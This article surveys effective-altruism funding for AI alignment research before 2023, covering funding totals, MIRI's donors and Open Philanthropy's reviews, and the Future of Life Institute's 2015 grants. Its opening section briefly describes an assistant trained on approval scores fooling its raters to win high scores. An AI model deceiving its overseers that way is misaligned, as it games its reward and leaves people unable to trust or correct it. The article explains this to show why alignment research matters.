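# Effective altruism funding for AI alignment research before 2023

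## What alignment research cost and who could pay for it

Until the end of 2022, a few wealthy donors paid for most of the research meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence under human control. Many of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Spending was about $1.75m worldwide in 2014 and tens of millions of dollars a year by 2019, which was small for research intended to prevent a catastrophe.

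AI alignment research deals with the AI systems themselves. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls a system aligned if its behaviour fits what some chosen party values, whether that party is one person, an organisation or all of humanity. Alignment is hard to achieve because training usually rewards a stand-in for what people want. An assistant trained on approval scores learns to get high scores, and a capable enough assistant might do so by fooling the people who give them. Alignment researchers look for training methods that avoid this problem, study what goes on inside trained models, or prove theorems about idealised agents.

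AI safety is a broader term than alignment, and in most funding data it also includes work on policy and strategy. Its definition is disputed, and a funding total can change severalfold depending on which projects the compiler counts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that simply including every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI fits badly with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk.

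### What the money bought

Most of the money paid for people's time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on mathematical theory, had the largest research group in the field at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75m, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Experiments on neural networks cost more per head. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated in 2025), Stephen McAleese compared tax returns and found that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that experiments on real models. As a rule of thumb, McAleese estimates that an employee costs about twice their gross salary. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add roughly 30 per cent, and offices, travel, events and computing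 make up the rest. By that estimate, a safety researcher at OpenAI costs around $600,000 a year.

Training newcomers is comparatively cheap. In a forum comment, McAleese estimated that SERI MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced mentors, cost about £500,000 a year, and guessed that £110,000 would pay for at least one full-time researcher.

### Why universities, governments and companies paid for so little

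University labs could at first afford the equipment for alignment research, because a handful of graphics processors was once enough to train a language model, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, also the largest donor in this field.) The obstacle was alignment's reputation. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". There was also a more practical problem. A computer science professor told Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, that anyone who switched to AI safety would stop getting grants and so could support fewer students.

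Government agencies rely on academic reviewers to choose what to fund, so they were also unlikely to fund a topic that professors found embarrassing. The US National Science Foundation spends about $1bn a year on computer science, but it had no programme for AI safety until 2023. That programme provided $20m over two years, and McAleese notes that $5m of it came from Open Philanthropy.

Companies had few safety problems to fix because the AI systems people feared did not exist. Before 2014, the research was also largely theoretical and had no obvious use in a product. That began to change as neural networks improved after 2012 and as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. Even so, the Centre for Effective Altruism could find only three or four full-time-equivalent safety researchers at Google DeepMind at the end of 2016, most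 of whom had just arrived, and perhaps one each at OpenAI and Google Brain.

### The argument that moved donors

Effective altruism took shape around 2010, among philosophers in Oxford and former hedge-fund staff in the United States. Its followers use evidence and calculation to decide where a donation or a career will do the most good. Their early favourites were cheap, well-tested remedies for poverty such as bed nets and deworming pills, and global health remained the largest cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), it received 44 per cent of the movement's money in 2019, against 10 per cent for AI. (80,000 Hours is the movement's careers-advice organisation.)

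To compare causes this different, effective altruists ask how large a problem is (importance), how far extra work would go towards solving it (tractability) and how little other people are doing about it (neglectedness). In the formal version the three multiply together, and the intermediate units cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

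Neglectedness, the last term, strongly favoured AI. The whole field spent $1.75m in 2014, so an extra $1m would have raised its resources by 57 per cent. The same gift would have added 2.5 per cent to the $40m that 80,000 Hours estimated for 2019.

The case for importance came from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today. If advanced AI could wipe out humanity, even a slight reduction in that risk is worth a vast number of lives, at least in theory. Future people also "can't vote or buy things", as 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts it, so governments and markets have little reason to look after them. For a longtermist, this explains why the usual funders didn't pay for alignment research and gives donors a reason to do so.

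The case for funding AI safety was weakest on whether the work would succeed. Taillandier and colleagues found that funders justified it mainly by the size of the possible reward, and much less by evidence of tractability. One of their interviewees, who gave mostly to a malaria charity, said that the huge expected values in longtermist reasoning were "kind of like magic numbers". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI in 2011, partly because so few people with relevant knowledge endorsed it. After 2014 he came to think that no established field had the relevant expertise, which made the missing endorsements much weaker evidence against MIRI. That inference is reasonable, but it removed the main outside check on the funding decision. Donors had already given millions of dollars because of the classic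 arguments for AI risk when Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who supported the field's growth, complained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2020 that those arguments had received too little scrutiny.

At a 2020 meeting, effective altruism's leaders said on average that AI should get 28 per cent of the movement's money and labour combined, about twice its share at the time.

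### Who had the money

Few people both accepted this argument and had millions of dollars to give. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana. He and Cari Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, mostly on the advice of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Jaan Tallinn was one of the engineers behind Skype. Elon Musk, whose wealth came from PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10m in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. Vitalik Buterin co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Sam Bankman-Fried owned much of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Small donors gave much less. McAleese guesses that members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, contribute about $1m a year to AI safety.

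Most of this wealth was in shares or digital tokens, so the amount available for research rose and fell with the markets. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had worried that no new donor as large as Good Ventures was appearing, but "spectacular asset returns" then changed the funding outlook.

### How the money could arrive

Who controls funded research depends on the terms of the payment. A restricted grant pays for a specified piece of work. For example, the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, awarded Lionel Levine of Cornell University $1.5m for alignment theory. With such a grant, the funder chooses the subject and usually gets a report, and a researcher who has a better idea halfway through must ask before spending the money on it.

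General support leaves that choice to the recipient, who may spend the money on anything within its mission. The Future Fund gave $490,000 on these terms to the ML Safety Scholars Program, which taught students. The donor gets no particular result in return, and the recipient formally gives up nothing unless the donor also negotiates a board seat. But an organisation that needs the same donor's money next year has a good reason to avoid displeasing them.

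Some donors let somebody else choose who receives their money, which is called regranting. The Long-Term Future Fund, whose median AI safety grant is $25,000, got about 40 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Regranting lets a large donor fund individuals and tiny projects without assessing each one, but the donor gives up the final decision, and the researchers answer to the fund rather than the donor.

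Cryptocurrency gifts can be large and sudden. In 2021, an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6m in cryptocurrency, and the Future of Life Institute received $665m. American taxpayers who donate tokens that have risen in value can usually deduct the gift and avoid the tax they would owe on a sale. The recipient need not give up any control, but the tokens may lose value before it sells them.

Equity is different because investors expect to get their money back with a profit. They receive shares, and often votes or a board seat. The founders give up some ownership and some freedom to do research that will never earn anything. Conjecture, an alignment company founded in 2022, raised $25m from venture capitalists. Counting such sums in full would overstate funding for safety research, since investors' money also pays for products and for building more powerful models. When Anthropic had raised over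 $7bn, McAleese estimated that its safety work was worth between $6m and $32m a year.

### How much there was, and why the totals disagree

The figures for the early years come from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Those for later years come from the 80,000 Hours estimate, a range the philosopher Toby Ord gave in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of grants and events in the field.

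| Year | Amount | Estimate by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending on work done that year |
| 2015 | $3.28m | Centre for Effective Altruism | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56m | Centre for Effective Altruism | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5m | Centre for Effective Altruism | Forecast made in February 2017 |
| 2019 | $40m | 80,000 Hours | Open Philanthropy's average grants for 2017–2019, plus a guess for other donors |
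| 2020 | $10m–50m | Toby Ord | Spending on reducing risk from AI |
| 2021 | $81.7m | *A genealogy of AI safety* | Open Philanthropy's grants alone |

The first four rows are comparable. They cover organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, including those doing strategy and outreach, plus a rough allowance of $300,000 for each company researcher. They exclude near-term policy and mainstream computer science on topics such as verification, even if that work might prove useful. In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did nearly all the spending. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of programme.

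Spending roughly doubled in each of those two years, but the amount of research probably grew more slowly. Several key people moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism warns that such a move could raise a researcher's cost in its model about tenfold.

The jump to $40m in 2019 is partly a change of method. 80,000 Hours counted only donors who gave under the banner of effective altruism, and no company teams at all. It also counted grants, where the earlier estimate had tried to count money as researchers spent it. How much this matters is clear from 2017. The forecast for the entire field was $10.5m, yet *A genealogy of AI safety* has Open Philanthropy alone giving $43.2m that year. Of this, $30m was a single grant to OpenAI, made a month after the forecast came out. (Confusingly, the dataset's figure for Open Philanthropy in 2016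 is $6.56m, identical to the older estimate for the whole field. The two numbers measure different things, and the match looks like a coincidence.)

Including or excluding policy work can change a total just as much. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55m over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute that covers AI safety and other security risks, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. An analyst could justify counting the full $55m in the 2019 total, a one-year share of $11m, or nothing.

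Estimates for universities are even more uncertain. McAleese put the academic contribution between $220,000 a year, counting only academics linked to effective altruism, and $64m, counting all the others too. McAleese's best guess was about $1m, because most of the academic groups that work on extreme risks depend on money from the same donors. Regranting can also lead to double counting. A dollar that passes from Open Philanthropy through the Long-Term Future Fund appears in both funders' records, so McAleese had to subtract it from one of them. McAleese also mistakenly gives the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 figure as about $9m, when the published forecast is $10.5m.

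The total for 2022 is the least certain. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $242m in individual grants for 2022 and 2023 together. Half of that, $121m, is probably too high for 2022, since large government programmes arrived only in 2023. McAleese's count for 2022 includes roughly $32m from the FTX Future Fund, some of which may never have reached the researchers. Neither count includes company teams. McAleese puts the safety work of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture at about $32m a year (range $19m to $54m), based mostly on guesses about how many people worked on it at each company.

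## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its donors, 2000–2022

MIRI, the oldest organisation in the field, has relied almost entirely on donations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its official purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after gaining tax-exempt status, and changed its name to MIRI in 2013.

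MIRI had 4,813 contributors by April 2026. The list below covers the main named donors from before 2023 and the anonymous investor who made the largest single gift of that period. The totals run to April 2026 and come mostly from MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which includes any matching money a gift attracted.

| Donor | Total given | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9m | Grants from 2016 |
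| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | at least $15.6m | Not on the public list; main gift in 2021 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4m | Mostly ether, in 2017 and 2021 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4m | Largely Jaan Tallinn's money |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6m | In Tallinn's own name |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.6m | Peter Thiel's foundation |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1.1m | A charity that supports research on extreme risks |
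| Long-Term Future Fund | $0.8m | |
| Jed McCaleb | $0.8m | Mostly XRP tokens, in 2014 |

The first three donors in the table gave about $37m, roughly three-fifths of the $61.6m in contributions that MIRI reported for 2010 to 2024.

### Small donors, Thiel and Tallinn

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was MIRI's first rich backer. In the winter of 2005–06 he matched donations up to $100,000, and he continued to give for years. MIRI publishes only his lifetime total, $1.6m, which was a large sum for such a small charity. In 2010 it received $756,002 in contributions from all donors, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

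The institute also earned some money in those years. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006. In 2011, service fees, presumably mostly from the conference, made up 30 per cent of revenue. The institute sold the conference in 2012, and service fees came to $1,203 the next year. Gifts made up at least 95 per cent of revenue every year from 2015 to 2020.

Small donors were still important to MIRI in 2015, the year Nate Soares became executive director. Soares (2015) reported that MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors that summer. These donations averaged about $2,400 per donor and made up 40 per cent of the year's contributions. Some donors have also worked for MIRI. Soares has given $33,230, and Marcello Herreshoff, whom MIRI hired as a researcher in 2017, has given $49,110.

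Jaan Tallinn both donated to the institute and argued for it. In a 2011 conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, he told Holden Karnofsky that the institute's conference spread important ideas. He also hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI system down if it began to behave strangely, but conceded that their value was hard to judge so far in advance. Karnofsky replied that this difficulty was exactly his issue.

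### GiveWell's critique of 2012

In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog (2010) that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He set out his reasons at length in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

Karnofsky raised three objections to the institute's theory. The first concerned its hope of proving, before anyone switched on a very powerful AI, that the AI would have "Friendly" goals. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked such a proof, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment and, by the institute's own account, even a small error could be fatal.

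Karnofsky also objected that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. An "agent" works out which action would best achieve a goal and then takes it, while a "tool" does the same calculation but shows the answer to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user. He thought that almost all software already worked as a tool, and that the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by concentrating on agents.

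Finally, he thought the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general AI that nobody had argued for properly. He estimated a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant.

Karnofsky was also unimpressed with the institute as an organisation. It had few achievements an outsider could check, and its staff seemed to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational. He doubted that even Thiel agreed with its arguments, since Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22 per cent of that year's budget. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund for later, because withholding it would give the institute a reason to improve.

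Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially on past competence, or ones that the institute had never answered clearly in writing. In the comments under the post, he listed reforms, such as having three or four people regularly check the bank accounts. Yudkowsky disputed the point about tools, arguing that getting the mathematics right for a safe tool was not much easier than for an agent.

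Yudkowsky admitted that he had been unable to run the organisation himself and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. It had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving. This is a reasonable defence of patient, unrestricted funding, but one could excuse any badly run charity with loyal donors in the same way.

The institute's filings show no sign that the critique reduced donations. Contributions rose from $664,211 in 2011 to $1.01m in 2012 and $1.33m in 2013, though they might have risen faster without it.

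### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that AI experts ignored the institute because they knew of strong counterarguments. His best guess at those arguments was the distinction between tools and agents. His *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) describes how he came to reject this explanation.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it because its message was so close to the institute's. Instead it drew wide and often favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that aligning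 an AI system's values with ours was a real problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him.

Changes in AI technology had also weakened Karnofsky's argument. He came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make agents much easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers, so a tool might not be able to explain its advice.

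In a summary for Open Philanthropy in September 2016, Karnofsky described himself as a former sceptic who had become an advocate for work on AI alignment, though he was not certain he had been right to change his mind. Open Philanthropy spent part of 2016 on the separate question of whether MIRI's research would help to solve the problem.

### The review of 2016

MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, looked for mathematical descriptions of how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. Open Philanthropy asked for noteworthy work from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five papers or results. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by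 its newer staff, because it wanted to judge whether one more new hire would make a valuable contribution.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unwritten and confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to compare impressions.

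The advisers had some prior contact with MIRI. Christiano had collaborated with its researchers, which was part of the reason Open Philanthropy avoided older papers. Steinhardt and Amodei had joined Karnofsky in questioning MIRI's leaders three years earlier, in a discussion transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). The field was so small that it would have been hard to find advisers who understood the work but had never met the people doing it. Any bias in MIRI's favour from this familiarity did not help it much.

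The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in a proof-checking system, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy concluded that a bright graduate student working without a supervisor might have produced all the work reviewed in one to three years. Around that time, MIRI spent about $2.5m in 18 months, though the money also paid for a lot of other work.

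Before the review, MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, a bad review is weak evidence that the work is poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of being unimpressed by good work and a 90 per cent chance of being unimpressed by poor work. A bad review then multiplies the odds that the work is good by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, which hardly changes them. A good review is stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.1, which doubles them.

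Any group with obscure results could make the same prediction, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress. Soares took the result calmly. In its response, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable, and noted that Soares had made the predictions with low confidence. But it argued that two of the papers the reviewers had marked down led directly to logical induction, which it considered much more important. Either MIRI had explained the papers badly, or nobody could have judged their importance from the papers alone.

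Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5m a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but instead gave $500,000 for one year. Its staff thought they could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5m a year, and they chose one that would signal their attitude accurately. Few people were qualified to judge MIRI's research, so Open Philanthropy's verdict on it might be wrong. MIRI also brought new people into the field, and it had described the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was interested. Part of the grant was thanks for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

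The grant was likely to continue for a second year. After that, Open Philanthropy planned to reassess it more deeply. To renew the grant again, it expected to need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning work, or some other new benefit.

### Why the grants grew

Open Philanthropy made its next grant sooner than planned, in October 2017, giving MIRI $3.75m over three years and aiming to cover about half of its budget. The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom the wider field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone with those qualifications who was so enthusiastic. The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants for AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like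 a special endorsement.

Most of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That can be enough for a funder willing to accept many failures for a few great successes. It also fits MIRI's prediction, which implies that praise should count for more than criticism. But Open Philanthropy had now heard from at least thirteen reviewers, and with the invented numbers above, thirteen independent reviewers of poor work would include at least one enthusiast about three times in four. Chance is a less likely explanation because the new reviewer had read a stronger result than most of the others had, but this was still a single opinion.

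A different group, Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support, made the next two decisions. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the committee combined its members' judgments to set the size of a two-year grant of $2,652,500, first awarded in February 2019 and increased that November. In 2020 the committee settled on $7,703,750, also over two years. For both grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Neither short write-up contains a new assessment of the research, so the public cannot tell which argument persuaded the committee to spend so much more.

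MIRI's research had become harder to assess. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep much of its new work private by default because it feared others might misuse it. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had wanted a case that was easier to evaluate. The committee may have had good private reasons for its decision, but outside reviewers had no papers to read for much of MIRI's new work.

Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $6,243,750 of the 2020 money, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. The remaining $1.46m was due from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with Delo, and other funders covered the gap, according to an update by MIRI (2020).

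### Cryptocurrency

In January 2014 Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment network, gave MIRI XRP tokens worth about $500,000, then its largest single contribution, as Cryptonewz's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* (2014) reported. MIRI did not sell them straight away. It lost $129,329 on asset sales that year, which may have included the tokens, but the filing summary does not identify the assets.

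MIRI received much more in 2017, when the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, rose steeply. An Ethereum investor gave $1.01m in May. In December MIRI's fundraiser raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, including $763,970 in ether from Buterin, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). The cryptocurrency donors and Open Philanthropy allowed MIRI to grow quickly, and its expenses rose from $2.1m in 2017 to $7.7m in 2020.

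MIRI's largest gift came in 2021, when an anonymous investor donated 3,001 MKR, tokens that give their holders a vote in running MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency project. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. The donor set one condition, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*: MIRI could spend at most $2.5m in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the last $5.6m only from 2025. This kept the institute from spending everything at once and guaranteed part of its budget for at least five years, without restricting what it could study. The condition seems to have worked as intended. MIRI still held $6.1m in time-restricted funds at the end of 2024 and none a year later, according to its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*.

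Just before MIRI announced that gift, Buterin surprised it with 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159. (The same year, Buterin gave far more to the Future of Life Institute.)

MIRI's records are inconsistent about the anonymous investor's earlier gifts. The 2021 announcement credits the investor with the $1.01m gift of 2017, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* dates the investor's gifts to 2018 and 2021 and attributes the 2017 gift to "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor". MIRI (2017) reported the $1.01m gift that July, so only the donor's identity is in doubt. The announcement is more likely to be wrong, because the transparency page deliberately distinguishes the two donors, but nothing MIRI has published settles the question.

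### How much came from one donor

The filings give total contributions for each year, and MIRI's announcements give the size of the largest gifts. Together they show how much MIRI depended on its largest donor.

| Year | Contributions | Largest donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.28m | Open Philanthropy | $0.50m | 22% |
| 2017 | $5.85m | Open Philanthropy | $1.25m | 21% |
| 2020 | $7.63m | Open Philanthropy | $4.4m–4.9m | 57–64% |
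| 2021 | $25.77m | Anonymous investor | $15.59m | 61% |

The amount for 2020 is a range because Open Philanthropy paid its grants in instalments. The lower figure is MIRI's own average for 2020 and 2021. The higher figure is what MIRI would have received if half of the new grant arrived in 2020, along with the $1.06m still due from the 2019 grant. Buterin gave another 17 per cent of contributions in 2021, so he and one other cryptocurrency holder supplied more than three-quarters of that year's total.

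The money came as MIRI was losing confidence in its own research. It reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 and scaled back its ambitions for alignment work. MIRI (2024) gave this as one reason it ran no formal fundraiser after 2019. In 2022, contributions fell to $1.6m while expenses were $5.3m, and MIRI drew on its savings. Its net assets fell from $29.6m at the end of 2021 to $15.2m at the end of 2024.

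MIRI asked the public for money again in December 2025. By then it was putting more of its effort into warning people about AI, and in 2025 it spent $3.8m on outreach and $1.8m on research. The fundraiser raised $3.4m of its $6m goal, with $1.8m from about 350 donors and $1.6m in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In early 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9m and Moskovitz gave $10m, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz's gift was 61 per cent of the $16.3m total, the same share that the anonymous investor had supplied in 2021.

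## The Future of Life Institute: Elon Musk's gift of 2015 and Vitalik Buterin's of 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit, received two very large gifts from individual billionaires. In 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10m for research and set a timetable for spending it. His money paid for the first open grants competition in AI safety. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency with a nominal value of about $665m, without conditions, but only a few per cent of it seems to have reached alignment researchers by the end of 2022.

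FLI was tiny when Musk came across it. The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded it in 2014 and ran it as volunteers. It took in $201,329 that year and reported no salaries until 2021, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

### The competition of 2015

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", the same meeting that settled Holden Karnofsky's doubts about the field. It also published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk pledged the $10m soon afterwards, and gave the researchers' agreement as the reason. (Musk's donations to OpenAI came later and were separate.)

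FLI set aside $6m for a first round. Small teams or individuals could apply for project grants, and larger groups could apply to set up a centre for policy and forecasting. FLI had nearly 300 applicants. Reviewers chose a shortlist, the finalists wrote longer proposals, and a panel met in late June to pick the winners. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* names 37 winning teams, which were to share about $7m over up to three years. FLI kept the remaining $4m for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

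The first round grew from $6m to about $7m because Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, and they concluded that FLI would have to reject promising work. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1m. Open Philanthropy's staff then attended the June panel and settled on the sum that would fund all the strongest proposals.

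Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives several reasons for the grant. Musk had capped the round at $6m and seemed unlikely to raise the limit. The round was also the first call for AI safety proposals aimed at mainstream academics, and Open Philanthropy worried that good researchers who were turned down might lose interest in the subject. It thought that some of the projects, but probably not most, would have found money elsewhere. It did not claim to know which research would matter, so it was pleased that the proposals differed so much.

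Open Philanthropy had some complaints about FLI. Before the second round, FLI asked it roughly how much money to expect and gave an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of FLI's reviewers. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. FLI was advising Open Philanthropy on the merits of the applications while also asking it for money, which gave FLI a reason to be optimistic.

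The people who ran, funded and applied to the competition often knew one another. Daniel Dewey, who did much of the administration, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy and worked on its review of MIRI. The largest award, $1.5m for a research centre, went to Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships, and thought that the panel had favoured neither academics nor the existing AI safety community. But its opinion is only limited reassurance, because it had close ties to the people involved.

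### How the rules shaped the result

Musk required FLI to spend his money evenly, at $2m a year for three years, which made short projects very awkward to fund. Applicants could propose one, two or three years of work, and most wanted about the same amount each year. If FLI gave $100,000 to a one-year project, it would have $1.9m left in the first year for three-year projects. Those projects would also cost $1.9m in each of the next two years. FLI would then have nothing to spend the remaining $100,000 on in either year, so the one-year grant would leave twice its own value unspent.

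Open Philanthropy's money had no such timetable, so it could pay for the shorter projects. Open Philanthropy also suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed.

FLI also limited overhead, the charge that a university adds to a grant for buildings, administration and other shared costs, to 15 per cent. American research universities often charge the federal government 50 per cent or more on top of a project's direct cost. A $100,000 grant leaves about $67,000 for research at 50 per cent overhead and about $87,000 at 15 per cent. The limit meant that more of Musk's money went to research, but universities had to accept less than usual, and some applicants didn't know whether or when they were supposed to negotiate this with their employers.

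The advice about budgets probably did more damage. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, but still required long applications. Several finalists told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds.

Bostrom's centre and four grants for conferences and education took about $1.9m of the total. That left roughly $5.2m for the other 32 projects, an average of about $160,000 each. Spread over three years, a grant of that size would pay for part of one researcher's time.

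Open Philanthropy noticed that the winning projects included little work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and thought the small budgets might be part of the reason. It never discussed the withdrawals with the people who withdrew, so this is a guess, though a sensible one. Technology companies were competing hard for deep learning specialists in 2015, and a small grant with a long application form would have appealed more to a philosopher or a theorist. Nobody could be sure then that deep learning would lead to the most capable AI systems. It did, so the field's first competition funded little work on the technology that alignment researchers later spent most of their time on.

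### What became of the projects

The awards covered far more than alignment. Michael Webb of Stanford studied how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial, Heather Roff studied human control of autonomous weapons, and Peter Asaro planned a book on who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. The alignment projects had mixed results.

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley worked on machines that learn what people value. In 2016 Russell and three colleagues published a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, with FLI as one of several funders. It describes a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded for satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those preferences are. The robot does better by learning from watching the person than by acting on a guess. The paper became one of the best-known theoretical proposals in the field.

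Owain Evans at Oxford worked on a problem with this kind of learning, which is that people often act against their preferences. Someone walking to a vegetarian café might pass a doughnut shop and give in. An algorithm that assumes people always choose rationally would infer that this person prefers doughnuts. In 2016 Evans and two colleagues published a method for inferring preferences that allows for temptation and mistaken beliefs.

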